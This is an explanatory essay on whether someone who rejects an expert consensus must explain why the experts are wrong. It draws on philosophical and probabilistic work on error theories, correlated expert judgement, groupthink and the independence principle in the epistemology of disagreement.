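# Must Someone Who Rejects an Expert Consensus Explain Why the Experts Are Wrong?

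## What is an error theory of expert opinion, and who demands one?

An error theory of expert opinion explains why a group of experts would hold a belief even if it were false. People who reject an expert consensus often hear that they must provide one, because if most experts are wrong, something must have misled them, and the dissenter should be able to say what. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether dissenters must provide such an explanation and how much they gain by having one.

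In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, the philosopher Bryan Frances describes a professional dietician who comes to think that the chocolate in most candy bars causes schizophrenia, after an investigation that other dieticians would call thorough. The dietician then learns from a survey of the profession that 18% of colleagues agree and 71% disagree. The rest take neither side, some because they find the question ill-formed and others because they find the evidence inconclusive. The question is what the dietician may now believe about chocolate.

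Frances allows that the dietician could reasonably keep the belief in some circumstances. The dietician might have a key piece of evidence that the others lack, or know that some terrible bias has ruined their judgment. The survey might have reached only seven people, or a virus might have killed almost everyone who agreed and spared everyone who did not. But he thinks a dietician with no good reason to believe anything of this kind would be unreasonable to keep the belief. The dietician also needs an answer to an obvious retort, which Frances puts in brackets: "what makes you think they don't have some key evidence you lack?"

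### The terms

Here, a consensus is agreement on a claim by a large majority of the people with relevant expertise. "Large majority" has no exact boundary. For his argument, Frances counts a view as a minority view when hundreds of specialists have an opinion on it and those who reject it outnumber those who accept it by about four to one. The dietician's 71 to 18 just about qualifies, and so do some well-known positions on free will. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Frances cites, 59% favoured compatibilism (the view that free will can exist even if prior causes determine everything we do), 14% favoured libertarianism (the view that we have free will and determinism is false), and 12% thought that there is no free will. At least 71% therefore rejected libertarianism without agreeing on an alternative, so experts can have a consensus against a view without having one for any other.

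A dissenter is anyone, expert or not, who believes what the consensus rejects. The dietician is one, and so is a dietician's neighbour who read about chocolate and schizophrenia on a blog, though their positions are very different.

First-order evidence consists of data and arguments that bear directly on the disputed claim, such as figures on how often heavy chocolate eaters develop schizophrenia. Higher-order evidence, such as disagreement among experts, bears on how reliably someone has judged the first-order evidence. The survey gives the dietician a reason to suspect a mistake somewhere in the investigation, even though it contains no facts about chocolate and the dietician may find no mistake on rereading the notes.

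An error theory weakens this higher-order evidence. Suppose that 71% of dieticians would have voted against the claim that chocolate causes schizophrenia whether or not it does, because of how they are trained or who pays them. Then their vote is poor evidence about chocolate, and the dissenting dietician can give it less weight. It does not follow that the dissenter is right. The definition includes the words "even if it were false", so a person can accept an error theory of a belief and still hold the belief on other grounds. Dissent also requires first-order evidence for the dissenter's view. When someone uses an error theory to argue that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused people to hold it, they are making a debunking argument.

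In moral philosophy, "error theory" has another sense, which comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). According to the textbook *Metaethics* (2011), Mackie held that moral judgements describe the world as containing objective moral values, that it contains none, and that all our moral judgements are therefore false. His error theory is the view that these judgements are false, whereas an error theory of expert opinion explains how experts could be wrong and leaves open whether they are. But Mackie also accepted that, because he was rejecting something nearly everyone believes, he had to explain how the belief arose. Mizzoni, in *Moral Realism, Objective Values And J.L. Mackie*, points to a passage where Mackie says his arguments should persuade us to give up the common belief in objective values only if we can also explain "how this belief, if it is false, has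 become established".

### Older versions of the demand

The idea is much older than Mackie. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, while discussing pleasure, Aristotle says we should state "not only the truth, but also the cause of error", because people more readily believe the true view once they have a reasonable account of why the false one looks true. He suggests, for example, that people overvalue bodily pleasures partly because such pleasures drive out pain, so people in great pain pursue great pleasure. His claim is weaker than the modern demand. He assumes the truth is already known and recommends the explanation as a way to convince others. He does not suggest that anyone must find the cause of an error before being entitled to call it an error, and the people he is correcting are not experts.

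A claim by the philosopher Keith Lehrer leads to something closer to the modern demand. According to Kelly (2006), Lehrer argued in 1976 that people who share the same information and have even minimal respect for each other as judges cannot rationally disagree, and that each should revise their view until they reach consensus. If Lehrer is right, anyone who rationally continues to dissent must have the beginning of an error theory, namely that the other side lacks some of the information or does not deserve even minimal respect as a judge of the matter.

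### Three ways of keeping a minority belief

Frances describes three reactions people have when they learn that experts disagree with them, all of which leave the belief in place. The example is Jack, a climate scientist who thinks there is no global warming and then learns that about 97% of climate scientists think there is.

In the no-process way, Jack says "Huh" and forgets about the survey. Frances notes that philosophers do something similar when they remark that disagreement is normal in philosophy and think no more about it. In the explanation way, Jack adopts an account of the survey on which it does not suggest that he has made a mistake. In the Moorean way, named after G. E. Moore, Jack thinks about the survey but does not explain it. He holds that his belief is much better supported than the premises of any argument against it. Most people sensibly respond this way to a clever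 "proof" that the positive integers add up to −1/12, but Frances doubts that many minority beliefs are nearly as secure as the belief that such a proof is wrong.

Explanations can take many forms, and Frances collects five. He wrote them for philosophers, but they carry over to other fields with little change:

- E1: The dissenter has conclusive evidence, which most other specialists lack, have misjudged, or have had to weigh against misleading evidence.
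- E2: The very best specialists on the question mostly share the dissenter's view.
- E3: Most of the specialists who appear to disagree do not really disagree.
- E4: A prejudice, selection effect or similar problem runs through the field and has badly distorted its reading of the evidence.
- E5: On this one question, the dissenter is a better judge than nearly all the specialists on the other side, because of extra evidence or a better assessment of the shared evidence.

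Only some of these are error theories. According to E2 and E3, the survey does not show a true consensus among the people who matter. E4 is a full error theory. E1 and E5 start from the dissenter's merits, and they explain the experts' error only if the dissenter can also say why so many trained people lack the evidence or have misread it.

Frances thinks that all five explanations are usually false, and that most people who believe one of them have no good reason to. For example, the best specialists seldom differ that sharply from the rest, though he allows that they may on whether vague words have hidden sharp boundaries. E5 is tempting because a similar claim is often true. A philosopher of language may well know more about vagueness than most philosophers do, but the relevant survey is of people who have also spent years on vagueness. On E4, he argues that a field that often went so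 badly wrong probably wouldn't have many ordinary members who got things right. When 99% of several thousand specialists are highly confident, he thinks the dissenter should usually give up both the explanation and the dissenting belief.

He grants that people who explain the experts away can reason correctly from a baseless theory about the experts to keeping a minority belief. In his example, a man named Arif hears a bump on a stormy night. Arif has three cats, two dogs and a creaky old house, yet he decides without good reason that an intruder is either upstairs or downstairs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and concludes that the intruder is downstairs. The inference is good, but the conclusion is as unjustified as the belief he started from. Likewise, a dissenter can sound coherent under questioning and still hold an unjustified belief, so it is more useful to ask how they came by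 their explanation.

Frances supports some of these verdicts with arguments, but he says that for others he is relying on his own experience of philosophy. He calls the frequency of E5 an empirical matter that he has not worked out how to assess. Klier, in *Reason Trumps All*, replies that the case against the explanation way fails, and that a relevant expert should evaluate the argument, whatever the consensus. A finding about philosophers also would not settle how often dieticians or engineers are wrong as a group.

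### What could lead a whole field wrong

E4 covers a great deal of ground, and the mechanisms it lumps together work differently. Five of them come up repeatedly.

One error theory is that experts have bad incentives, earning money, promotion or approval for something other than being right. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Be Contrarian?*, gives the example of highway signs. Officials who place the signs often want to placate residents who dislike through traffic, so a driver with a map can sometimes pick a better exit than the one on the sign. Hanson thinks medical advisers similarly recommend treatment too often, compared with doing nothing.

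A subtler problem is framing, where experts may correctly answer the question their field usually asks, but the disputed claim depends on a different one. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* contains a good example, though he uses it for another purpose. Astronomers once dismissed space travel as infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but the dispute depended on whether anyone could produce that acceleration, and the astronomers had no special knowledge of that.

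Another explanation is that the experts have not taken some fact or argument into account. Dissenters like this explanation because it is flattering and accuses nobody of bad faith, but it is often wrong. Lewis describes a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must put low-paid workers out of a job, and who thinks this settles the matter. Yet 38 economic experts polled in the United States, who presumably knew this argument, were about evenly divided on whether the minimum wage would reduce the employment of low-skilled workers, and overall they leaned in favour of the minimum wage.

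Selection into a field can make expert opinion lopsided even if nobody reasons badly after joining. Theists are far more common among philosophers of religion than among philosophers generally. According to Frances, this is because a large share of philosophers of religion were already confident Christians and entered the subfield for that reason, not because a fair sample of agnostics entered it and found the arguments persuasive.

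The last of the five is herding, in which experts adjust to each other's opinions, so that a hundred opinions provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones would. Lewis gives an example with three people. Adam gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice gives it 0.4. Beatrice takes Adam's view seriously and moves to the midpoint, 0.6, while Adam doesn't move. Charlie's own estimate is 0.4, and he averages it with the other two's current figures to get 0.6. If he had averaged the three original estimates, he would have got about 0.53. Charlie has counted Adam's estimate one and a half times, and in a larger group the distortion can grow until people defer to a consensus that few of them would have reached alone. Lewis's remedy is for people to report the probability they reached on their own, and to keep it separate from the one they hold after deferring to others.

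### The dispute of 2017

Much of the recent argument about error theories goes back to October 2017, when Lewis's essay appeared alongside the opening chapter of a book by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, described the book as being about when, if ever, it is rational to act as if one knows better than the leading experts. Lewis defended a strong form of epistemic modesty, the policy of letting the opinions of peers and experts largely fix one's own degree of belief. On his version, one's own conviction should count for no more than that of any one other equally able person, for much the same reason that the average of many readings from a poor thermometer is more accurate than a single reading. He was therefore unimpressed by accounts of what is wrong with the experts. He asked anyone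 offering one "How are you better?", since amateur economists may share the ideological biases of professionals while knowing less economics. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, argued instead that one should first ask whether a system gives anyone both the power and the incentive to correct its mistakes. He calls a system inadequate when its incentives leave even known, valuable improvements unmade. He thought an outsider could reasonably conclude from the published criticism that the Bank of Japan, one such system, was getting monetary policy wrong.

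### How strong is the demand?

People who ask dissenters for an error theory may be making any of at least three demands, which differ in strength. Much confusion results from defending a weak demand and then applying a strong one.

In its strongest form, the demand is that no one may reject an expert consensus without explaining why the experts are wrong. Hanson comes close to this in *On Disagreement, Again*. He writes that if you have about as much expertise as the people you disagree with, you may reject an apparent consensus only if you can identify a particularly strong way in which the topic distorts the thinking of most people who consider it. Weak clues are not enough. His model is a wife who tells her half-asleep husband that he is snoring. The husband denies it, but she can stand her ground because she knows what is impairing his judgment and knows that it is not impairing hers.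 Hanson makes an exception for a specialist who knows nearly as much as anyone alive but has no credentials, and who works on a topic where insight brings no quick money or status. Others could have reached the same conclusion before but had little to gain from it and no easy way to persuade the world, so the experts' silence is weaker evidence against it.

The economist Scott Sumner, in Econlib's *how confident should you be* (2022), states a rule for outsiders that sounds equally strict. He argues that if he read an attack on the theory of evolution and could not answer it, he should still not accept it, because roughly 99% of scientists support evolution and presumably have reasons for rejecting the attack that he does not know. He compares this to G. K. Chesterton's reformer, who may not clear away a fence until he can say what it is for. Sumner himself opposes federal deposit insurance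 in the United States, against most of his profession, but says he is willing to do so only because he believes he understands why other economists favour it.

But Sumner wants the dissenter to know the experts' reasons, while Hanson wants the dissenter to identify a cause that made the experts' minds unreliable. Only the kind of explanation Hanson wants is an error theory. A dissenter could meet Sumner's demand by reciting every argument that climatologists give, and still have no idea why climatologists would find those arguments convincing if they were bad. Another could try to meet Hanson's demand with an elaborate theory about research grants without being able to state a single climatological argument.

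A milder version treats agreement with the majority as a default that has exceptions. The software developer Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky quotes as an opponent, recommended starting from the majority opinion and leaving it only "for good and convincing reasons". Finding one's own opinion sound would not be enough. An error theory could be such a reason, but Finney's wording allows others, such as a striking new experiment. The dissenter still bears the burden of proof but may choose how to meet it.

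On the weakest version, an error theory is one piece of evidence among others, and dissent is a matter of degree. Sumner suggests giving a weight *f* to one's own view and 1 − *f* to the consensus view, with *f* differing from subject to subject. Suppose the dietician, after the survey, puts *f* at 0.3. Learning that the profession has a serious conflict of interest might raise it to 0.45. That may be enough to justify a proper study of chocolate, but the dietician should still think that the colleagues are more likely to be right. A dietician without any such explanation would not have to lower *f* to zero.

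On this graded version, it also matters which conclusion the explanation supports. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson objects to Yudkowsky that broken institutions do not by themselves show which of several disputing experts is right. *Contrarian Excuses* lists "Standard Experts Are Biased" among the bad defences that contrarians like to give. Hanson maintains that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that a contrarian who wants more than the usual credence should point to strong outside indicators that go with contrarians being right. A bias in the dieticians' profession would lower the value of their vote, but the dietician would still need a reason to think that the error lies in the direction of chocolate being dangerous.

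## How much does an explanation of error weaken the evidence of a consensus?

If an error theory makes dissent more reasonable by degrees, a short probability calculation can show by how much. The result depends heavily on how likely the error theory was before anyone looked at what the experts believe.

Let H be the dissenting claim, C the experts' rejection of it, and E the error theory. For Frances's dietician, H is the claim about chocolate and schizophrenia, and C is the survey in which most of the profession rejected it. Let E be the theory that candy makers' money has influenced the profession so much that dieticians would reject the claim whether or not it is true. The numbers below are only illustrations.

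### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds for a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 80% has odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4:1. Odds are convenient because, under Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

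Suppose that before the survey, the dietician's own investigation gives odds of 4:1 for H. If chocolate is harmless, the profession would probably reject the claim, so let P(C|not-H), the probability of C if H is false, be 0.8. If chocolate is dangerous and nothing like E is happening, most dieticians would probably have noticed the danger, so let the probability that they reject the claim be only 0.04. The likelihood ratio of the survey is then 0.04/0.8, or 1/20. The odds for H fall from 4:1 to 1:5, and its probability falls from 80% to 17%.

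### Adding the error theory

With the error theory in play, the experts could have come to reject a true claim in two ways, either because E is true or through some other mistake. Adding the two together gives

P(C|H) = P(C|H, E) × P(E) + P(C|H, not-E) × P(not-E).

This formula assumes that E is as likely if H is true as if H is false. Otherwise it would need P(E|H) in place of P(E). The example also assumes that candy money doesn't change how often dieticians reject the claim when chocolate is harmless, because they would mostly reject it anyway. If E is true, dieticians are as likely to reject the claim when it is true as when it is false, so P(C|H, E) is 0.8.

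Now suppose the dietician thinks there is a 5% chance that E is true. Then P(C|H) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95, which comes to 0.078. The likelihood ratio is 0.078/0.8, or about 0.1, and H ends up at 28% instead of 17%. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Probability of E | Probability of C if H is true | Likelihood ratio | Odds for H | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no error theory) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 17% |
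| 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.0975 | 0.39 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.525 | 2.1 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 80% |

The last row shows the most an error theory can do. If the dietician is certain of E, the survey has no weight, and the probability of H returns to the 80% it had before. E cannot raise it further, because E contains no evidence about chocolate. A dietician whose investigation had given odds of 1:10 for H would still think H only 9% likely after proving that candy makers had bribed the whole profession.

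The exception is when the assumption behind the formula fails. For example, candy makers might be twice as likely to buy influence if they knew their chocolate was dangerous. Discovering the payments would then double the odds for H, but only because the payments would be evidence about chocolate as well as an explanation of the survey.

Many error theories also explain less than this one does. If candy money raised the chance of wrongly rejecting the claim to 0.4 instead of 0.8, the survey would still have a likelihood ratio of 1/2 even if we were certain about the money, and the probability of H would rise no higher than 67%.

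In the original example, the probability of E has to reach about 21% before H is as likely as not. Merely finding a theory conceivable doesn't justify the dietician in giving it that probability. Raising E from 5% to 50% takes evidence that is 19 times as probable if E is true as if it is false. Leaked contracts might be that strong, but a general feeling that industry money corrupts people would not be.

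### Why the theory looks better to the convinced

Suppose a second dietician also gives E a 5% chance but is already certain that chocolate causes schizophrenia. After seeing the survey, this dietician has to explain why the profession rejects a true claim. The chance that candy money is corrupting the profession and produces the rejection is 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04. The chance that there is no such corruption and the dieticians made some other mistake is 0.95 × 0.04, or 0.038. These chances are almost equal, so E is now 51% likely.

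The probability of E has risen tenfold without any new fact about candy makers. A colleague who is certain that chocolate is harmless would leave E at 5% after seeing the same survey, and the first dietician, who began with odds of 4:1, should put it at 18%. None of them has made an arithmetic mistake. Their answers differ because the survey surprises only people who believe H, and those people need E to explain it.

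It would be a mistake for the convinced dietician to try to persuade the first one by saying there is about an even chance that candy money corrupted the profession. Using 51% as P(E) in the formula would raise the probability of H to 68%, when the correct answer is 28%. The 51% already assumes that H is true, so using it to defend H is circular. This mistake is easy to miss, because someone who has believed something for years may forget how plausible the story about the experts seemed beforehand.

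### When the arguments are strong enough

A dissenter with enough first-order evidence doesn't need an error theory. If the dietician's investigation had given odds of 1000:1 in favor of H, the survey would cut them to 50:1, and H would still be 98% likely. The dietician would conclude that the profession had gone wrong without knowing how. The 0.04 in the example covers this possibility, since professions sometimes make mistakes that nobody can explain at the time. Proving E as well would raise the probability of H only from 98% to 99.9%.

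On this calculation, nobody has to explain the experts' error before rejecting their view. But the calculation assumes the 1000:1 figure, and doesn't settle whether a person should trust an argument that seems that strong to them when the experts don't find it convincing.

### A hundred experts are not a hundred witnesses

The figure of 0.04 may look too generous to the dissenter. If 100 dieticians judge the matter independently, and each has only a 60% chance of being right, the chance that 70 or more of them are wrong is about one in a billion. Odds of 1000:1 in the dissenter's favor would not be nearly enough to outweigh evidence that strong.

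This is the reasoning behind a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and almost infallible when the group is very large. But real experts are not independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people's judgements can be statistically dependent even when the people have not influenced each other. They may have read the same misleading report or learned the same method. One person's error is then evidence that the shared source is bad, which makes it more likely that the others are wrong too. When the source is bad enough that each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

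A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always err together, the judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, a hundred experts are worth about 4.8 independent experts, and a thousand are worth just under 5. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for panels of AI judges, the number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join. The reason, set out in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), is that averaging people's judgements removes their individual slips but leaves whatever error they have in common. Similar limits have been familiar to statisticians for decades. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found them to be "remarkably low".

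*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates how this affects unanimous verdicts. Each of 14 advisers was right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a common factor, this happened in the simulations about once in 2,000 questions at a correlation of 0.2 and once in 66 at 0.5. (These correlations are between hidden variables that determine whether each adviser is right, so they are not quite the same as the ρ in the formula above.) Someone who saw only the unanimous verdicts could not tell whether all 14 advisers were right or all 14 were wrong.

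Expert opinion still has value despite all this. When two independent experts who are each right 90% of the time agree, they provide odds of 81:1, more than enough to outweigh the dietician's 4:1. A dissenter who shows that a hundred experts amount to two independent ones has therefore removed much less of the evidence than it may seem.

### What a second opinion adds

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs. Goldman proves this by splitting the likelihood ratio of two agreeing experts, X and Y, into two factors. The first is the likelihood ratio of X's opinion alone. The second is the probability that Y agrees with X when the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when it is false. For a blind follower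 both probabilities are 1, so the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X 80% or 40% of the time, provided Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra does work for a follower who meets Goldman's condition, but real followers often don't, because many of them do at least some checking. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer to a logic problem but has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake. If Beth is right five times in six, we should be 83% confident in her answer alone and 91% confident once Chad has checked it and still agrees. His agreement adds less support than an independent answer from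 someone as good as Beth would.

Experts' opinions can also be redundant when nobody has copied anyone. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell male chickens from female ones by the way they strut. Their method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. They all say that a certain chicken is male. Dawn, who uses an equally reliable method based on head movements, says it is female. A bystander should think the two answers equally likely, even if the millions discovered their method separately and have never met. Barnett counts two people's opinions as completely dependent if someone who knew one opinion could have predicted the other with certainty. If every dietician judges chocolate by the same kind of study, and studies of that kind cannot detect a slow effect on the brain, the dieticians' agreement adds little to the evidence from one such study.

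### Evidence that is too good to be true

So far, more agreement has never weakened the case for the consensus view. But if there is some chance that the experts share a failure, each additional person who agrees can be evidence that they do, until further agreement weakens the case.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyze a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments with eyewitnesses, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13.3% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. They also assume that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before any witness is called.

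If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to about 94%, the highest that unanimous identifications can bring it. Each further identification lowers it, to about 58% after ten witnesses and 52% after thirteen, barely higher than before anyone testified. Because memory is poor, ten witnesses in a fair line-up would almost never all pick the same person, even a guilty one. Ten unanimous identifications therefore raise the probability that the line-up was biased from 1% to about 83%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three.

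Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for most capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if all its judges found him guilty. In their model, guilt becomes less likely as the guilty votes approach unanimity, so the rule makes statistical sense. Gunn and colleagues chose the strength of the bias arbitrarily, and they warn that the exact curves are probably wrong, partly because judges talk to each other.

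The result also assumes that witnesses in a biased line-up are no more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. If they were even slightly more likely to pick the guilty one, the probability of guilt would fall for a while and then rise again as more witnesses agreed. Many biases in a profession are probably like this. Dieticians who take money from candy companies, for example, might still find it harder to ignore a real danger than an imaginary one.

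The line-up also shows why an error theory limits how strong the evidence from a consensus can be. Suppose dieticians are wrong only when candy money has corrupted them, and there is a 5% chance that it has. The survey's likelihood ratio would then be 0.05, so the survey could lower the odds of H by a factor of at most 20. Adding more dieticians, or better ones, would not raise that limit unless their opinions also made the corruption less likely.

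### When disagreement strengthens the experts' case

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Finnur Dellsén applies similar reasoning to science. He argues that a layperson should often trust a theory more when a few experts reject it than when none do, because unanimity may be the result of groupthink. By this he means that once a majority had formed, nearly all the remaining experts adopted its view without looking at the evidence. His formula has the same structure as the dietician's, with groupthink replacing candy money.

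In his example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Support for the theory is then strongest when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the support is only about as strong as if 86 did. This is because groupthinkers tend towards unanimity, while 49 independent experts, each with a 90% chance of being right, would all be right less than 1% of the time. Exactly five of the 49 would dissent about 32 times as often.

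Dellsén also proves a more general result. If independent experts would practically never agree on a false theory, then a consensus with some dissent is better evidence than unanimity exactly when the ratio of its probability to that of unanimity is higher for independent experts judging a true theory than for groupthinkers. He thinks this often holds, and that the 97% agreement on human-caused global warming is plausibly stronger evidence than 100% would be. He excludes matters such as the rough shape of the Earth, where experts are so unlikely to be wrong that anyone would expect unanimity.

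His argument is about laypeople who have little evidence besides the experts' opinions. He accepts that it is much weaker for someone with strong reason to believe the experts have missed an important piece of evidence, and most dissenters think they are in that position. But the argument still poses a problem for one common way of defending dissent. If a dietician supports her view about chocolate by citing the 18% of colleagues who share it, and also says that dieticians merely follow the herd, the colleagues she cites are evidence against her claim about herding.

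Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that experts' disagreement about other questions can strengthen the evidence of their consensus. One of his examples is climate scientists' disputes about a possible pause in warming, which climate sceptics have used as a reason to distrust what the scientists agree on. If scientists simply followed their peers or some authority, he argues, they should have agreed about the pause too. Their failure to do so suggests that they look at the evidence, which gives outsiders more reason to think that the evidence justifies the conclusions they share. In terms of probability, the disputes support the consensus theory if they are more likely when that theory is justified than when it is not. Dellsén argues that this is usually so, because a group that agrees on an unjustified theory probably agrees too easily in general.

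One could reply that if experts with the same evidence disagree, some of them must be irrational, which is a reason to trust none of them. Dellsén answers that experts often have different evidence or background beliefs, and that widespread disagreement shows at most that some are irrational. The rational ones still belong to the consensus, he argues, and would not have joined it without good evidence. This last step is weaker than the others, because an outsider can't tell how many experts are rational, and the rational ones may all have seen the same misleading evidence.

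The argument works best against error theories that apply to a whole profession. If dieticians argue fiercely about salt, fat and fasting, it is hard to believe that they agree about chocolate because dieticians always go along with each other. The dissenter could say that they conform only on chocolate, but would then need a reason why chocolate is special. Money from candy companies would be such a reason, because it would affect what dieticians say about chocolate without stopping them from disagreeing about salt. Their disagreements about salt are therefore hardly any evidence against that explanation.

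## Must the explanation be independent of the disputed arguments?

A dietician who believes the candy-money theory only out of certainty about chocolate cannot use the theory to defend the claim about chocolate without arguing in a circle. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, the philosopher David Christensen proposes a general rule, Independence, against such circularity. When people are deciding whether to change their minds about a claim, they should not rely on the reasoning behind their initial view to assess how reliable an opponent is about it.

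Without a rule that the explanation must be independent of the disputed arguments, a person who believes P could argue that P is true, that a critic who denies P is therefore wrong, and that the critic's opinion doesn't matter this time, however reliable she usually is. Christensen notes that a non-expert could use this tactic to dismiss large numbers of experts. The tactic works as well for false beliefs as for true ones.

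Christensen (2018) explains in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* that Independence applies directly only to the assessment of reliability. A dietician who has found a good reason, apart from the evidence about chocolate, to discount the colleagues' opinion may then rely on that evidence as before.

### From Independence to an error theory

Independence seems to lead to the demand for an error theory as follows:

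1. Experts are reliable about their subject unless there is reason to think otherwise, so their rejection of a claim is strong evidence against it.
2. A dissenter may discount this evidence only with a reason to think the experts less reliable than usual about this claim.
3. By Independence, that reason cannot come from the dissenter's own arguments for the claim.
4. A reason to distrust the experts that does not rely on the disputed arguments is an error theory.
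5. So a dissenter needs an error theory.

The first premise is plausible for dieticians, whose training and past successes give outsiders a reason to trust them that has nothing to do with chocolate, but it would not be plausible for everyone. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, Christensen says that people must give way only when they have strong positive reasons, independent of the dispute, to respect those who disagree. A paranoid conspiracy theorist may dispute so much that setting aside all the disputed matters leaves hardly any reason to think him reliable.

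The second premise leaves out the possibility that the dissenter's evidence outweighs the experts' opinion even when that opinion gets its full weight. A dietician whose argument supports the claim at odds of 1000:1 could accept the survey at face value and still believe the claim. But those odds are the dietician's own estimate of how good the argument is, and the survey is a reason to doubt that estimate. A defender of Independence will say that the dietician cannot use the argument itself to defend the estimate. Philosophers who think correct reasoning is enough to justify dissent reject this reply.

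The fourth premise needs the most scrutiny. Some reasons for distrust are clearly error theories. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, a listener at a music contest thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father. Parents tend to overrate their children, so the listener can discount the father's opinion without relying on any judgment about the two performances. The listener may be quite fallible about parents, perhaps more so than about music, but the father's disagreement is no reason to doubt that parents tend to overrate their children. Other cases show that a person can have independent grounds for standing firm without an explanation as good as this one.

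### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five friends who agree to add a 20% tip to their bill and split it equally. One diner works out in his head that each share is $43, and a friend gets $45. The two usually agree, and when they have disagreed, they have been right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more than usual. Christensen thinks the diner should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

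The diner gains no advantage from being able to follow his own calculation and finding that it seems right. If asked before the bill came, he would have said that the two of them were equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed. He already knew then that his own calculation would seem right to him, and nothing has happened since to change his answer.

In the extreme version, the friend says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner may remain confident that she is wrong. This seems to violate Independence, because he would naturally say that a share can't exceed the total, which is also why he rejects $450. Christensen answers that the diner has an independent reason to trust himself. He has compared the figure with the total, a check that goes wrong much less often than mental arithmetic, and his friend probably hasn't. He would have rejected $450 even if his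 own calculation had produced it.

The diner's high confidence isn't enough. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, each carrying three six-digit numbers that the holder must add up. The diner adds the numbers on his friend's ticket and finds that the sum doesn't match the winning number. He is now even surer that she has lost than he was when he knew only the odds. Then she adds the numbers herself and says she has won. Unless she is joking, he should become far less confident, because they disagree only about a sum, and she is as good at sums as he is.

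Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, objects that comparing $450 with the total was part of the diner's original reasoning, so he cannot appeal to it without breaking the rule. Christensen distinguishes relying on a piece of reasoning from relying on facts about it. The diner can remember making the check without assuming that he made it correctly. It is harder to explain how he knows that his friend didn't make the check, since his evidence is that her answer fails it. But he could have said in advance that two people who both make such an easy check will hardly ever disagree about the result, and that he can vouch only that he himself made it.

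The diner's knowledge of himself matters more in another version of the case. Both friends now use pencil, paper and a calculator, check their work repeatedly, and still arrive at $43 and $45. Christensen says something very odd must have happened. One of them may be joking, lying, drunk or hallucinating. The diner knows he is sincere and has no memory of taking drugs, but he can't be nearly as sure about his friend. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey calls such self-knowledge "personal information". It gives the diner a reason to trust his answer that doesn't depend on the answer being $43, and he could have stated that reason before seeing the bill. Lackey thinks such cases count against Independence, but the diner's reason seems to satisfy it.

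The diner also knew that he was sincere and sober when they did the sums in their heads, but that hardly helped him then. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of making a slip in mental arithmetic, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the friend is joking or impaired, which the diner can rule out in his own case. If exactly one of them is wrong, the odds that it is the friend are only 1.01:1. If careful checking reduces the chance of a slip to one in a million, those odds rise to 101:1, because slips are now much rarer than jokes or impairment.

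These cases show that the fourth premise is too strong. The diner who hears $450 doesn't know how his friend reached that figure, and the diner with the calculator doesn't know whether the friend is drunk or joking. Each has only a reason to think the friend is more likely to be at fault.

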